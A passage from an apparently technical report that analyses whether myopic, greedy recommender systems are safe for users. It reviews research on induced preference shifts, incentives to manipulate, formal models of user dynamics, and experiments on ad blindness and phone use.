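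Their second example is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and she doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and approve of what happens to Diana. No formula based on the ratings alone can favour intervening with Diana but not with Bob, so a standard of welfare has to draw on something besides the ratings.

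Work in this literature commonly judges later days by one of three standards: the user's preferences on arrival, the preferences the user would have had without the system, or the preferences the user endorses on reflection. These standards often give different results. Every comparison in the table is with a balanced feed.

| What the service does | By preferences on arrival | By preferences without the service | By preferences on reflection |
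|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a pop fan into a jazz fan, who is glad of it | worse | worse | better |
| Keeps a user on betting streams who would have tired of them, and wishes he had | better | worse | worse |
| Shows conspiracy videos to a user whom friends would have converted anyway, and who would regret it on reflection | worse | better | worse |

#### Preferences on arrival

This standard protects Bob if he arrives in his natural state, but if he arrives as a conspiracy theorist, it favours keeping him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

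Scoring by initial preferences can even reward a system for changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant scored by his initial preferences does well by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would then rate every round at −10.

#### Preferences without the system

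In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally want to know how a user's preferences would develop if the user could see and weigh everything in the catalogue. Nobody can collect that data, so they use the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that chooses at random. This only roughly approximates having no recommender, because a random feed also affects people.

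They use both this standard and the initial preferences as cautious benchmarks. A policy that moves users far from either deserves a closer look, though the change may be harmless or even good. The jazz fan example shows why it is a mistake to treat every such departure as harm. Doing so would also count a teaching program as harmful, since its purpose is to change people in ways that would not have happened otherwise.

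#### Preferences on reflection

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to both other standards because those standards treat welcome changes in preferences like unwelcome ones. They propose using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so he would welcome a cookery channel that changed his taste.

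People also care how their preferences change. They may welcome a change that comes from learning something and resent the same change if someone tricked them into it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change someone should ask them before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what a film contains.

This standard seems closest to what people mean by harm, but it is the hardest to apply. A recommender can't tell from clicks alone whether something is a guilty pleasure. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change the user's meta-preferences first, after which the user would approve of whatever else it changed. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but no one knows how easily a recommender could shift them.

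#### Agreement among all the user's possible selves

One way to avoid choosing a standard is to require unanimity. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. That would allow influence that all these selves welcome. In the examples of Bob and Diana, however, only doing nothing qualifies, because the natural Bob and the tired Diana both object to any intervention. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a recommender, which has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use a feed ranked by upvotes as the default, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

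In the model of broad and narrow tastes, a user who loses their broad tastes is worse off by all three standards if they arrived with those tastes, would have kept them without the service, and do not endorse the loss. The harm at (0.65, 0.9) therefore does not depend on a controversial choice between standards.

### Influence without an incentive

A recommender has *influence* if its recommendations change the user state, whether or not it gains anything from this. There is an *incentive to influence* if changing the user state raises a policy's score on the training objective. Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" more broadly, for any case in which every optimal policy influences the user, even as a side effect. The narrower meaning is more useful here because the main argument for myopic training concerns only what the system gains.

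Krueger and colleagues make that argument. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by learning what its users like or by making them easier to predict. The second method pays off only later, so a system scored on the present response alone gains nothing from it. Krueger and colleagues focus on incentives because nobody can list every way of manipulating people and assign each a suitable penalty. (Whether a particular training process really is myopic is a separate question.)

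At (0.5, 0.9), this works as intended. A sensational item earns 0.1 less immediately than a balanced one, but has a 0.2 chance of moving the user from a state worth 12 to one worth 18. That chance adds 0.95 × 0.2 × 6 = 1.14 to the item's long-run value, so training on the long-run total favours the sensational item. Training on immediate responses leaves out the 1.14, so the user stays broad.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a more general account, using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to control a variable only if a path leads from its choice, through that variable, to a reward that training counts. Myopic training doesn't count tomorrow's reward, so it removes the path that runs through tomorrow's tastes.

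But the path remains if the user can change before the scored response is complete. For example, if a service treats a whole evening's viewing as one response, an opening clip that makes the user angry can raise that evening's score. A system trained on "immediate" responses would then still have an incentive to make people angry.

Farquhar and colleagues' own method keeps the later rewards but calculates them as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default choice. They illustrate it with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1. The short route is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push that person into the river. Under ordinary training, the agent learns to push. If training instead values each route as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent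 takes the long route. It takes the short route if the person falls in by accident.

In the model of broad and narrow tastes, this method makes the same choices as the greedy policy. The calculation holds the user's tastes broad, so the service compares 0.6 a day with x a day. It shows balanced items at (0.5, 0.9). If a user's tastes have narrowed for some other reason, it shows sensational items.

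#### The influence that remains

If x is 0.65, both methods show sensational items to a broad user because those items earn more today. The narrowing of the user's interests is a side effect. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prevent it. They consider this partly an advantage, since a system should not try to stop people from being persuaded by a good argument.

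For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues add a condition called *stability*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they also describe a user who finds radicalising content the most interesting, and in their simulation, preferences drift even when the recommendations are random.

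So removing the incentive to cause a harmful change helps when a system would have to aim at that change to bring it about, but not when recommending the most attractive item causes the harm anyway.

Myopic training can even make things worse. At (0.65, 0.3), a sensational item gains 0.05 today and has a 0.2 chance of moving the user from a state worth 12 to one worth 6. Training on the long-run total would teach the system to keep the user's tastes broad. Myopic training leaves out future losses as well as future gains, so the system narrows the user's tastes even though this lowers its own long-run total.

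#### Short and long horizons

Carroll and colleagues use distinctions of this kind to reconcile earlier papers that disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. They find three effects of the horizon:

- A system cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if training looks only five steps ahead.
- Some influence has an initial cost and becomes worthwhile only over a longer horizon. Bob's conversion pays from the third round on. At (0.5, 0.9), narrowing the user pays when β is above 0.625.
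- Some influence is profitable at first and costly later, so a longer horizon discourages it. At (0.65, 0.3), the best policy keeps the user broad when β is above about 0.45.

Clickbait is their example of the third effect. It gets a better response today but makes users trust the service less afterwards. The policy of always showing clickbait is optimal only with a one-step horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

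A myopic system, which gives no weight to later clicks, can also keep a user in a bad state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he rates conspiracy theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100, so the system keeps showing them to him. He would return to his natural state if the system did nothing for one round.

### Four premises

The case for a greedy recommender's safety can be set out as an argument with four premises.

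1. The item with the highest immediate reward leads the user to states no worse than the reference policy's item would.
2. The reward tracks welfare. In any given user state, an item with a higher reward is at least as good for the user that day.
3. The service's estimates of these rewards stay accurate.
4. Training scores each recommendation only by the immediate response.

The system learns to show the item with the highest estimated immediate reward (premise 4), and that item has the highest actual reward (premise 3). It is therefore at least as good for the user today as the reference item (premise 2), and the user begins tomorrow in a state at least as good as under the reference policy (premise 1). The same reasoning applies on every later day.

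The repetition also assumes that, given the same items, a user who begins the day in a better state has at least as good a day and ends it in at least as good a state. The argument does not require greedy choice to be optimal for the service, so the user is safe even at (0.5, 0.9), where greedy choice is not optimal.

#### If the best item today leads somewhere worse

At (0.65, 0.3), suppose that the user really does enjoy a sensational item slightly more than a balanced one that evening, that the service knows every response rate exactly, and that training is myopic. Only premise 1 fails, and the user's tastes become narrow after five days on average.

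Most of the argument depends on Premise 1, a claim about people that response rates alone cannot establish. The service can measure that x is 0.65, but to find out whether sensational items narrow people's tastes, it would have to wait some time and then compare users who saw them with similar users who didn't.

#### If the reward does not track welfare

Suppose users finish 70% of celebrity-quarrel compilations but regret watching them, and finish 60% of concert recordings and are glad they watched. Neither kind of video changes users' tastes, so premise 1 holds. The greedy policy shows quarrels every evening, though concerts would be better for users. A service can therefore do lasting harm without changing its users' tastes, by repeatedly showing them the worse option.

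#### If the estimates become inaccurate

In the (0.5, 0.9) example, balanced items are the best immediate choice for a broad user. Suppose 15% of users are already narrow and the service can't tell which ones, so it uses the average rate across all users for each type of item. The average is 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.56 for sensational items and 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.54 for balanced items, so the service shows sensational items to everyone.

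By the next day, a fifth of the broad users have become narrow, which raises the narrow share from 15% to 32%. The average for sensational items is now about 0.63, so the service's data appear to confirm its choice, although the rate for broad users is still 0.5. Krueger and colleagues call a change that a system causes in its own future data *auto-induced distributional shift*. Here the error begins once more than one user in eight is narrow, and it grows with each day's recommendations.

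#### If training counts later responses

With (0.5, 0.9) again, suppose the service can tell broad users from narrow ones and knows all the rates. Greedy choice would be safe, but a system trained on the long-run total learns to show sensational items, because they give a total of 16.33 rather than 12.

Premise 4 is needed here because premise 2 compares items only within a single user state. The narrow user yields a reward of 0.9 and the broad user only 0.6, although the narrow user is worse off. If rewards measured welfare on a common scale across states, the narrow user would have to yield less than the broad one. A long horizon would then tend to protect the user, as it does at (0.65, 0.3), and premise 4 would remove that protection.

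Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a scale is available, even if the service asks people for ratings instead of counting clicks. If the natural Bob knew that the system added up his ratings over time, he could protect himself by rating conspiracy theories far below −100. The converted Bob could respond by rating them far above 100, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

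## How users would have to respond

Whether Premise 1 holds depends on how users change after they see an item. Several groups have proposed rules for that change, and greedy recommendation is both optimal and safe under some of them but neither under others. To isolate the effect of these changes, we assume for now that the service knows every current response rate and that, for a user in a given state, an item with a higher reward is at least as good for the user that day as one with a lower reward. Any harm then comes from changes in the user's state.

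In the simplest model, the user's state may change, as when interest in football rises during a World Cup, but recommendations do not affect how it changes. Greedy choice then gives the user the best item each day without making later days worse, so it is optimal for every β and safe relative to any reference policy.

### Influence that fades

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast content. Over time this may shorten users' attention spans and reduce their engagement with longer material. To see what greedy choice does in such a case, let p be a user's patience, between 0 and 1, with

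p_(t+1) = 0.8 p_t + 0.2 after a long film,

p_(t+1) = 0.8 p_t after a short clip.

The effect of any single item shrinks by a fifth each day, but the service can renew it daily. Patience tends to 1 when the user watches only films and to 0 when the user watches only clips. A film earns 0.3 + 0.4p, a clip earns a fixed amount c, and the reference policy is to show a film every day. We also assume that losing patience makes the user worse off outside the service, because books and long conversations become harder to enjoy. At β = 0.95 there are three cases.

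- If c = 0.6 and the user arrives with full patience, a film earns 0.7. Greedy choice shows films every day, which is both optimal and safe.
- If c = 0.6 and the user arrives with p = 0.5, a film earns only 0.5. Greedy choice shows clips forever and collects 12. Films would earn 0.5, 0.54, 0.57 and so on, approaching 0.7, for a total of 13.17. Greedy choice is neither optimal nor safe.
- If c = 0.75, greedy choice always shows clips. This is optimal, because a film never earns more than 0.7, but the user's patience disappears.

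Both lines of the patience rule are instances of a linear rule that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse for a user's interest μ in an item that the service keeps showing:

μ_(t+1) = (1 + k) μ_t + b.

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially, except from one exact starting point. Fading therefore limits how far a user's interest can move, but where it settles depends on what the service keeps showing.

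*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who react against a platform's influence and also listen to their neighbours in a social network. Under some conditions, repeated recommendations eventually stop directly affecting a reactive user's opinion. Such a user can also prefer a platform that adapts its recommendations to one that keeps them fixed, even while consuming less content on it, so a service that measured only consumption would rank the fixed policy higher.

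### Boredom without recovery

Suppose each showing of an item permanently lowers its reward and leaves all other items unchanged. The items are then the deteriorating arms discussed earlier, for which greedy choice is optimal at every β. Whether greedy choice is safe depends on how one compares the days.

In the earlier example, one series gives rewards of 10, 8 and 5, and another gives 9, 7 and 1. Suppose these rewards measure how much the user enjoys each episode. The reference policy finishes the first series before starting the second.

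| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Reference | 10 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Greedy, running total | 10 | 19 | 27 | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Reference, running total | 10 | 18 | 23 | 32 | 39 | 40 |

Greedy choice leaves the user worse off on days four and five, so it fails the requirement that no later day be worse. But the running total is never lower under greedy choice, because the user has had the best episodes sooner.

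Greedy choice would count as safe if safety were defined by running totals instead, but that definition would also allow a service to give someone a wonderful year and then a string of bad ones, as long as the bad years never cancelled out the good one. A catalogue that keeps growing is a better solution where it is available. If a new item worth 10 arrives every day, greedy choice gives the user 10 every day, and no reference policy does better on any day.

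If boredom wears off after a rest, the items are recovering arms, and greedy choice may no longer be optimal either.

### Taste reinforced by exposure

Exposure can also increase a user's interest. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the user clicks on item a with probability σ(μ(a)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). After each showing,

μ(a) rises by δ(a) if the user clicks, and falls by δ(a) if not.

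An interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click, so when δ(a) is positive, interest tends to move further from 0. An item with an interest of 1 starts with a 73% chance of a click. If δ(a) is 0.01 and interest moves at its average rate, about 450 showings raise that chance to 99%.

Greedy choice is optimal in this model if the service shows one item at a time and δ is the same positive number for every item. This follows from comparing two items when the user's reaction to each depends on the same random draw. Any draw that produces a click on the less interesting item also produces one on the more interesting item, so the more interesting item remains more interesting. It therefore has both the higher immediate reward and the higher index, as with the identical language courses earlier.

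This argument fails if items differ in δ. Suppose a user's interest is 1 in item A, with δ = 0.001, and 0.5 in item B, with δ = 0.01. Greedy choice shows A, which has a 73% chance of a click, compared with 62% for B. But if interest in B changed at its average rate, it would overtake interest in A after about 145 showings of B, so a service that gives enough weight to future clicks should start with B.

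Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 for 100 items and showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. They measured how far the user's interests moved from their starting point. The greedy policy, which knew the true interests, moved them faster than two standard learning algorithms did, and a random feed moved them most slowly. Under every policy except the random one, both the items served and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items.

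A policy that always picked the items with the largest δ produced the fastest change. Jiang and colleagues describe it as maximising long-run engagement, but this can't be right for an item the user dislikes at the start, since showing it repeatedly would tend to increase the dislike. In their own results, the policy drove some interests strongly down. The comparison still suggests that a planner looking for tastes that grow quickly could change users more than a greedy one.

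Some obvious remedies didn't work for the greedy policy. Adding a little random noise to its rankings sped up the drift in users' interests, because the noise sometimes brought up items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts slowed the drift again. Adding new items stopped the drift under the random feed and under a learning algorithm that had to try every new item first. But the greedy policy still drove interests to extremes at every tested rate of adding items, because it could keep showing the same old ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that a service can prevent this by limiting how often it shows each item, provided that enough new items arrive to fill the gaps.

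Whether this change is harmful depends on which interests are strengthened. Greedy choice turns a user whose strongest initial interest is chess into a chess enthusiast, and one whose strongest initial interest is betting into someone who can't stop betting. It is safe here only if the interests it strengthens are no worse for the user than those the reference policy would strengthen.

#### When the system learns from the tastes it changes

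Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a response to one item to predict responses to others. In their own model, the system describes the user and each item by lists of numbers and combines them into a score s. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s), but the true probability is

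σ(s) + γ m(s) r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 s e^(−s²).

Here γ measures how easily the user changes, and m(s) is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s). With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 79%. At a score of 2, the two figures are nearly equal, at 88.1% and 88.6%, because users with firm opinions barely change.

The system receives more positive responses than it predicted and raises the score. The user's liking then exceeds the prediction again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items vary in every direction the system can represent, this process has only one resting point, where every score is zero, and that this point is unstable. If the item features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero without changing sign.

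The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, since r(s) always pushes the user in the direction of the current score. In this model the service could stop the drift by no longer updating its predictions, and in the simulations slower updates did reduce it. Kalimeris and colleagues vary how strongly the system favours items with high scores, with greedy choice as the limiting case, but they don't compare greedy choice with the long-run optimum. The closer the system came to greedy choice, the faster it concentrated on items that the user already seemed to like. As it did so, the overall strength of the user's preferences grew more slowly on artificial data but faster on data from film and music ratings.

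They also simulated users with a taste for objectionable items, which made up a small share of a catalogue of 100,000. Cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% didn't stop the system from finding these items and showing them more and more often. It reached them through ordinary items that resembled them.

### Tastes drawn towards or away from an item

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste and each item as directions, written as vectors p and q of length 1. The reward is their inner product p·q, which is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After the service shows q, the new taste has the direction of

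p + η (p·q) q,

where η is the strength of the effect. Taste turns towards an item that the user likes and away from one that the user dislikes.

If the service keeps showing one item that the user likes, the angle θ between taste and item shrinks according to

tan θ_(t+1) = tan θ_t / (1 + η).

With η = 0.1 and a starting angle of 60°, the reward begins at 0.5. After ten showings, the angle is 34° and the reward is 0.83. After thirty, they are 6° and 0.995. The total loss, compared with a service that earns 1 from the first day, never exceeds about 17, however long the service runs. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising reward is almost trivial in this model, because repeating *any* item the user likes even slightly keeps the total loss bounded.

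Greedy choice first shows the item closest to the user's taste. Seeing it moves the user's taste even closer to it, so the service shows that item forever. The loss is small, but the user's taste collapses onto that one item. If many users start near the same item, their tastes become alike. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*.

A service can keep a user's taste roughly where it was, but it earns less reward by doing so. Suppose the user's taste points to 0° and the two available items are at 30° on either side. Greedy choice picks one of them and turns the user's taste by 30°, while the reward rises from 0.87 to 1. If the service instead chooses between them at random each day with equal probability, the two pulls balance on average and the reward stays near 0.87. Preserving the user's taste therefore eventually lowers the reward by about 0.13 a day compared with greedy choice.

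This balance can last only if users become less impressionable over time. Otherwise, each item shown keeps shifting their tastes one way or the other. The service also has to know a user's initial taste, or infer it from responses that its recommendations are already changing. And the goal of keeping tastes fixed assumes that the preferences users arrive with are the right standard.

### Users who leave

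So far the user has always come back, or left at a rate that the service could not affect. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, let the chance of leaving depend on the item. A user clicks on an item with probability P and stays. If the user doesn't click, they leave for good with probability Λ. Each showing therefore ends the relationship with probability Λ(1 − P), and repeating one item earns

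P / (Λ(1 − P))

clicks in expectation. When all users are alike, the optimal policy always shows the item with the highest value of this ratio. If Λ is the same for every item, that is also the item with the highest click rate, so greedy choice is optimal.

Greedy choice may not be optimal otherwise. An item with a 60% click rate that drives away half of the users who don't click gets 3 clicks per user on average. An item with a 50% click rate that drives away only a fifth of the users who don't click gets 5.

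When users differ, the service also learns something about the user from each click. Ben-Porat and colleagues consider two types of user and two kinds of article, which we can call economics and sport. In this example, every user leaves after the first article they don't click on.

| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Sport | 0.40 | 0.39 |

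Sport has the higher average click rate at first, 0.394 against 0.368. Readers who stay are slightly more likely to be type x, so the service should eventually switch to economics. The optimal policy switches at the seventh article. A greedy policy that updates the type probabilities after each click switches only after 20 clicks, because it does not account for the greater loss of future clicks when a type x reader leaves. The delay loses only about 0.00002 clicks per user, since hardly anyone stays long enough to be affected.

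*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that the optimal policy in a model of this kind can outperform the greedy one by any factor. In its example, half the users like a category with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.1. Always showing that category earns about 9.55, nearly all of it from the first group. If everyone likes a second category with probability 0.6, greedy choice always shows the second, because 0.6 is above the first category's average of 0.525, and it earns 1.5. With 0.99 in place of 0.95, the first category would earn about 50 and greedy choice still 1.5. The earlier guarantee that greedy choice earns at least a fraction 1 − β of the optimum doesn't apply here, because how long a user stays depends on the item shown.

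Whether leaving harms the user depends on the reference policy. If the reference is no service at all, a user who leaves returns to the reference. If it is a better feed that the user would have kept watching, a user who leaves loses that feed. A policy that maximises the time until departure could also keep users who would be better off leaving.

The audience changes as users arrive and leave, even when nobody's tastes change. *Stay or Stray* (2026) assumes fixed tastes but lets the arrival rates of mainstream and niche users evolve together with the recommender. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how a recommender that maximises immediate engagement can produce lasting disparities between groups or drive the disadvantaged group away. A policy with a longer horizon might accept some loss of engagement now and give that group more exposure to keep it from leaving.

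### Creators who adapt

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* also argues that the right definition of fairness depends on how both users and creators behave. Creators matter for premise 1 because what the service shows one person can affect what is later available to everyone else.

In one example, a documentary maker quits unless at least 1,000 people watch each day. For 900 users, a documentary earns 0.7 and the next best item 0.5. Another 100 users would get 0.02 less from a documentary than from their favourite quiz show. Greedy choice gives every user their best item, so the documentary has only 900 viewers and its maker quits. From then on the service loses 900 × 0.2 = 180 a day. Showing the documentary to the other 100 users too would have kept it going, with a loss of only 100 × 0.02 = 2 a day. Greedy choice is neither optimal nor safe for the 900, even though no user's tastes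 changed and each of them saw their favourite item on the first day.

### A simulation of shifting preferences

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues compared myopic and long-run training on the same simulated users. The simulation represents each preference and each item as an angle on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two angles match. The users' preferences start around 130°.

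At each step the recommender offers a mixture of items, and the user is more likely to pick an item if it is common in the mixture or close to their preference. The user also expects future feeds to look like the present one. They tend to adopt a new preference that such feeds would satisfy, while still giving 90% of the weight to their current preference. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

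The users also choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80°, and much less randomly near 270°. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving them towards 270°, where their choices are easier to predict.

Carroll and colleagues trained one policy to maximise the immediate response and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximise the long-run total with a discount factor of 0.99. They scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They call the change under a random feed the *natural preference shift*. They also trained versions of both policies on the sum of the three scores, which penalises recommendations that suit only the preferences the system has induced.

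| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(The figures are averages over 1,000 simulated users, and the sums differ slightly from the totals of the rounded entries.)

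The ordinary reinforcement-learning policy got the most engagement but scored 35% lower than the myopic one on the sum. It gathered users' preferences near 270°, while under a random feed they drifted towards the other peak, at 80°. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing under the reinforcement-learning policy had slightly negative value. The myopic policy shifted preferences the same way, but less strongly, and scored 40% lower than the penalised reinforcement-learning policy. So greedy choice was neither optimal for engagement nor safe by these measures, although it did less damage than planning ahead for engagement alone.

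The penalised policy leads on the sum partly because Carroll and colleagues trained it on that same sum. A more informative result is that its engagement was only about 8% below the myopic policy's, while its score by initial preferences was three times as high. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it gave up more engagement, about 30%.

A real service can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 10,000 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. They then used that model to train new policies. When tested on the simulated users themselves, the penalised reinforcement-learning policy scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked when the system had to estimate preferences. The method assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, though it still worked when that rule was moderately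 wrong.

These results come from an assumed user model. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-run planner would gain from shifting users' preferences, and they say real settings need not have this property. The size of the gap between the policies is therefore weak evidence about any actual service.

The baseline is also open to dispute. In this simulation, the random feed itself moved people towards 80°, and nothing makes that a better outcome than 130° or the result of a well-chosen feed. *Constructive Alignment* similarly proposes limiting how far a policy may move preferences from those under a reference policy, but adds that the appropriate reference depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

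### The weakest condition that is enough

These models show that premise 1 doesn't require users to stay the same, or their changes to be small or temporary. The weakest sufficient condition among those considered here is that, in every state the user can reach under greedy choice, the item with the highest immediate reward leads to user states no worse than the reference policy's item would. If chance affects what happens next, this means that for every level z,

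P(next state is at least as good as z | greedy item) ≥ P(next state is at least as good as z | reference item).

The condition has to hold only in states the user can reach. In the patience example with c = 0.6, it fails at p = 0.5, because greedy choice would show a clip. But a user who arrives with full patience sees only films and never reaches that state, so greedy choice is safe for them. The service would have to check the condition separately for each kind of user who might arrive, and again if something outside the service, such as an illness, lowered a user's patience.

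The condition also requires a ranking of user states. If a news feed makes someone better informed but more anxious, one has to decide whether the new state is better or worse than the old one before checking the inequality.

The table gives the result for each model, still assuming known response rates and rewards that track welfare within each user state.

| How users or creators respond | Is greedy choice optimal? | Is greedy choice safe? |
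|---|---|---|
| The item has no effect on later states | Yes, for every β | Yes |
| The effect of each item fades | Depends on the rewards and the starting state | Only if the greedy items sustain a state at least as good as the reference items do |
| Boredom with an item is permanent | Yes, for every β | Yes by running totals, but some later days can be worse |
| Clicks strengthen interest equally for all items | Yes, for every β | Only if the strengthened interests are no worse for the user |
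| Clicks strengthen interest more for some items | Not in general | Only if the strengthened interests are no worse for the user |
| Liking runs ahead of the system's predictions | Not established | Only if the amplified tastes are no worse for the user |
| Taste turns towards liked items | Total loss is bounded | No, if the standard is keeping initial tastes |
| Users may leave after an item they don't click | Yes if users are alike and every item carries the same risk of leaving after no click; otherwise the loss can be very large | Only if leaving is no worse than the reference |
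| Creators quit without a large enough audience | Not in general | Not in general |
| Users adopt preferences that suit the expected feed (2022 simulation) | No | No, by either preference baseline |

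## What experiments show about users' later behaviour

Premise 1 requires that the item with the highest immediate reward leave users in a state no worse than the reference item would. A good way to test this is to randomly assign users to two groups, show the groups different items for a while, and then show both the same items. If the groups still behave differently, the earlier items changed their state. Observing users only while they see different items is a weaker test, because people who feel angry the evening they see hostile posts may have been changed by them or may only be reacting to what is on the screen.

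Few experiments include that second step, and those that do are about ads and phone use. The best-known experiments on social media feeds measured people during the treatment or very soon after it.

### Learned responses to ads

Engineers at Google have used the two-step test on search ads, which the company selects and ranks much as a video service ranks videos. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they measure *ad blindness*, a learned tendency to ignore ads, and its opposite, *sightedness*. They first run an ordinary A/B test, usually for about three months, in which some browsers get a new version of the ad system, B, and others keep the old version, A. Each browser stays in its group throughout. Then every browser gets A, so any difference in clicking between the groups during this *post-period* comes from what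 people saw before.

The first three months can't show this on their own because B also changes clicks directly. The direct effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it varies with the seasons and other system updates. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to remove the direct effect with a statistical model.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so a second experiment measures users' learning while the treatment is still running. Every day, a new random set of browsers gets B for that day only, after almost always getting A before. The long-term group also sees B that day, so the difference in clicks between the two groups shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

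Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. People's willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted these shifts in willingness reasonably well. The fading influence in the earlier patience example has the same shape. The related conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), measures quality by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to.

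A made-up example shows how such learning can mislead an ordinary test. Suppose a change raises ad clicks by 2% at once, while growing blindness eventually lowers them by 3%. If the learning has a time constant of 60 days, the change in clicks after t days is, in per cent,

2 − 3(1 − e^(−t/60)).

The effect on clicks is about +1.7 after a week, −0.3 after ninety days and −1 in the long run. A team that decided after a week would adopt a change that eventually reduces clicks.

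Google used its findings to change its ad auction in 2011, adding the long-term effect of showing an ad to the ranking function. It also used them to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. In this report's terms, Google added an estimate of continuation value to the immediate reward because ranking by immediate reward alone was not optimal.

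That is stronger evidence against the optimality of greedy choice than against its safety, since someone who learns to ignore poor ads may be no worse off. The measurements are also averages over the whole population of browsers. Browsers that keep the same identifying cookie for months may be unusual, but Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain their results, because such a bias would depend little on ad quality.

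*Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* reports three large natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, with 10 million users, in which people avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive ads. This supports the assumption in the departure models that the item shown can affect whether a user returns.

### Habits that outlast their cause

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether the time people spend on their phones affects how much they use them later. The study analysed data from 1,933 American adults with Android phones. From spring 2020, an app recorded how long each person used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined.

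A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150, which is about $2.50 per hour given up. The researchers told them about the bonus three weeks in advance and kept recording their use for six weeks after it ended. Compared with people who had no bonus, their use changed as follows.

| Three-week period | Change in use, minutes a day |
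|---|---|
| Bonus announced but not yet in force | −5 |
| Bonus in force | −56 |
| First period after the bonus | −19 |
| Second period after the bonus | −12 |

Both groups faced the same incentives after the bonus ended, so the last two rows show carry-over. Between those rows the effect shrinks by about a third, or roughly 2% a day. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the total reduction after the bonus would be almost as large as the reduction during it. This extrapolates from two estimates, but an effect that fades this slowly would matter a good deal in the earlier bound on influence. If increases in use carry over in the same way as reductions, an item that keeps someone watching for an extra hour today could add most of another hour of viewing later.

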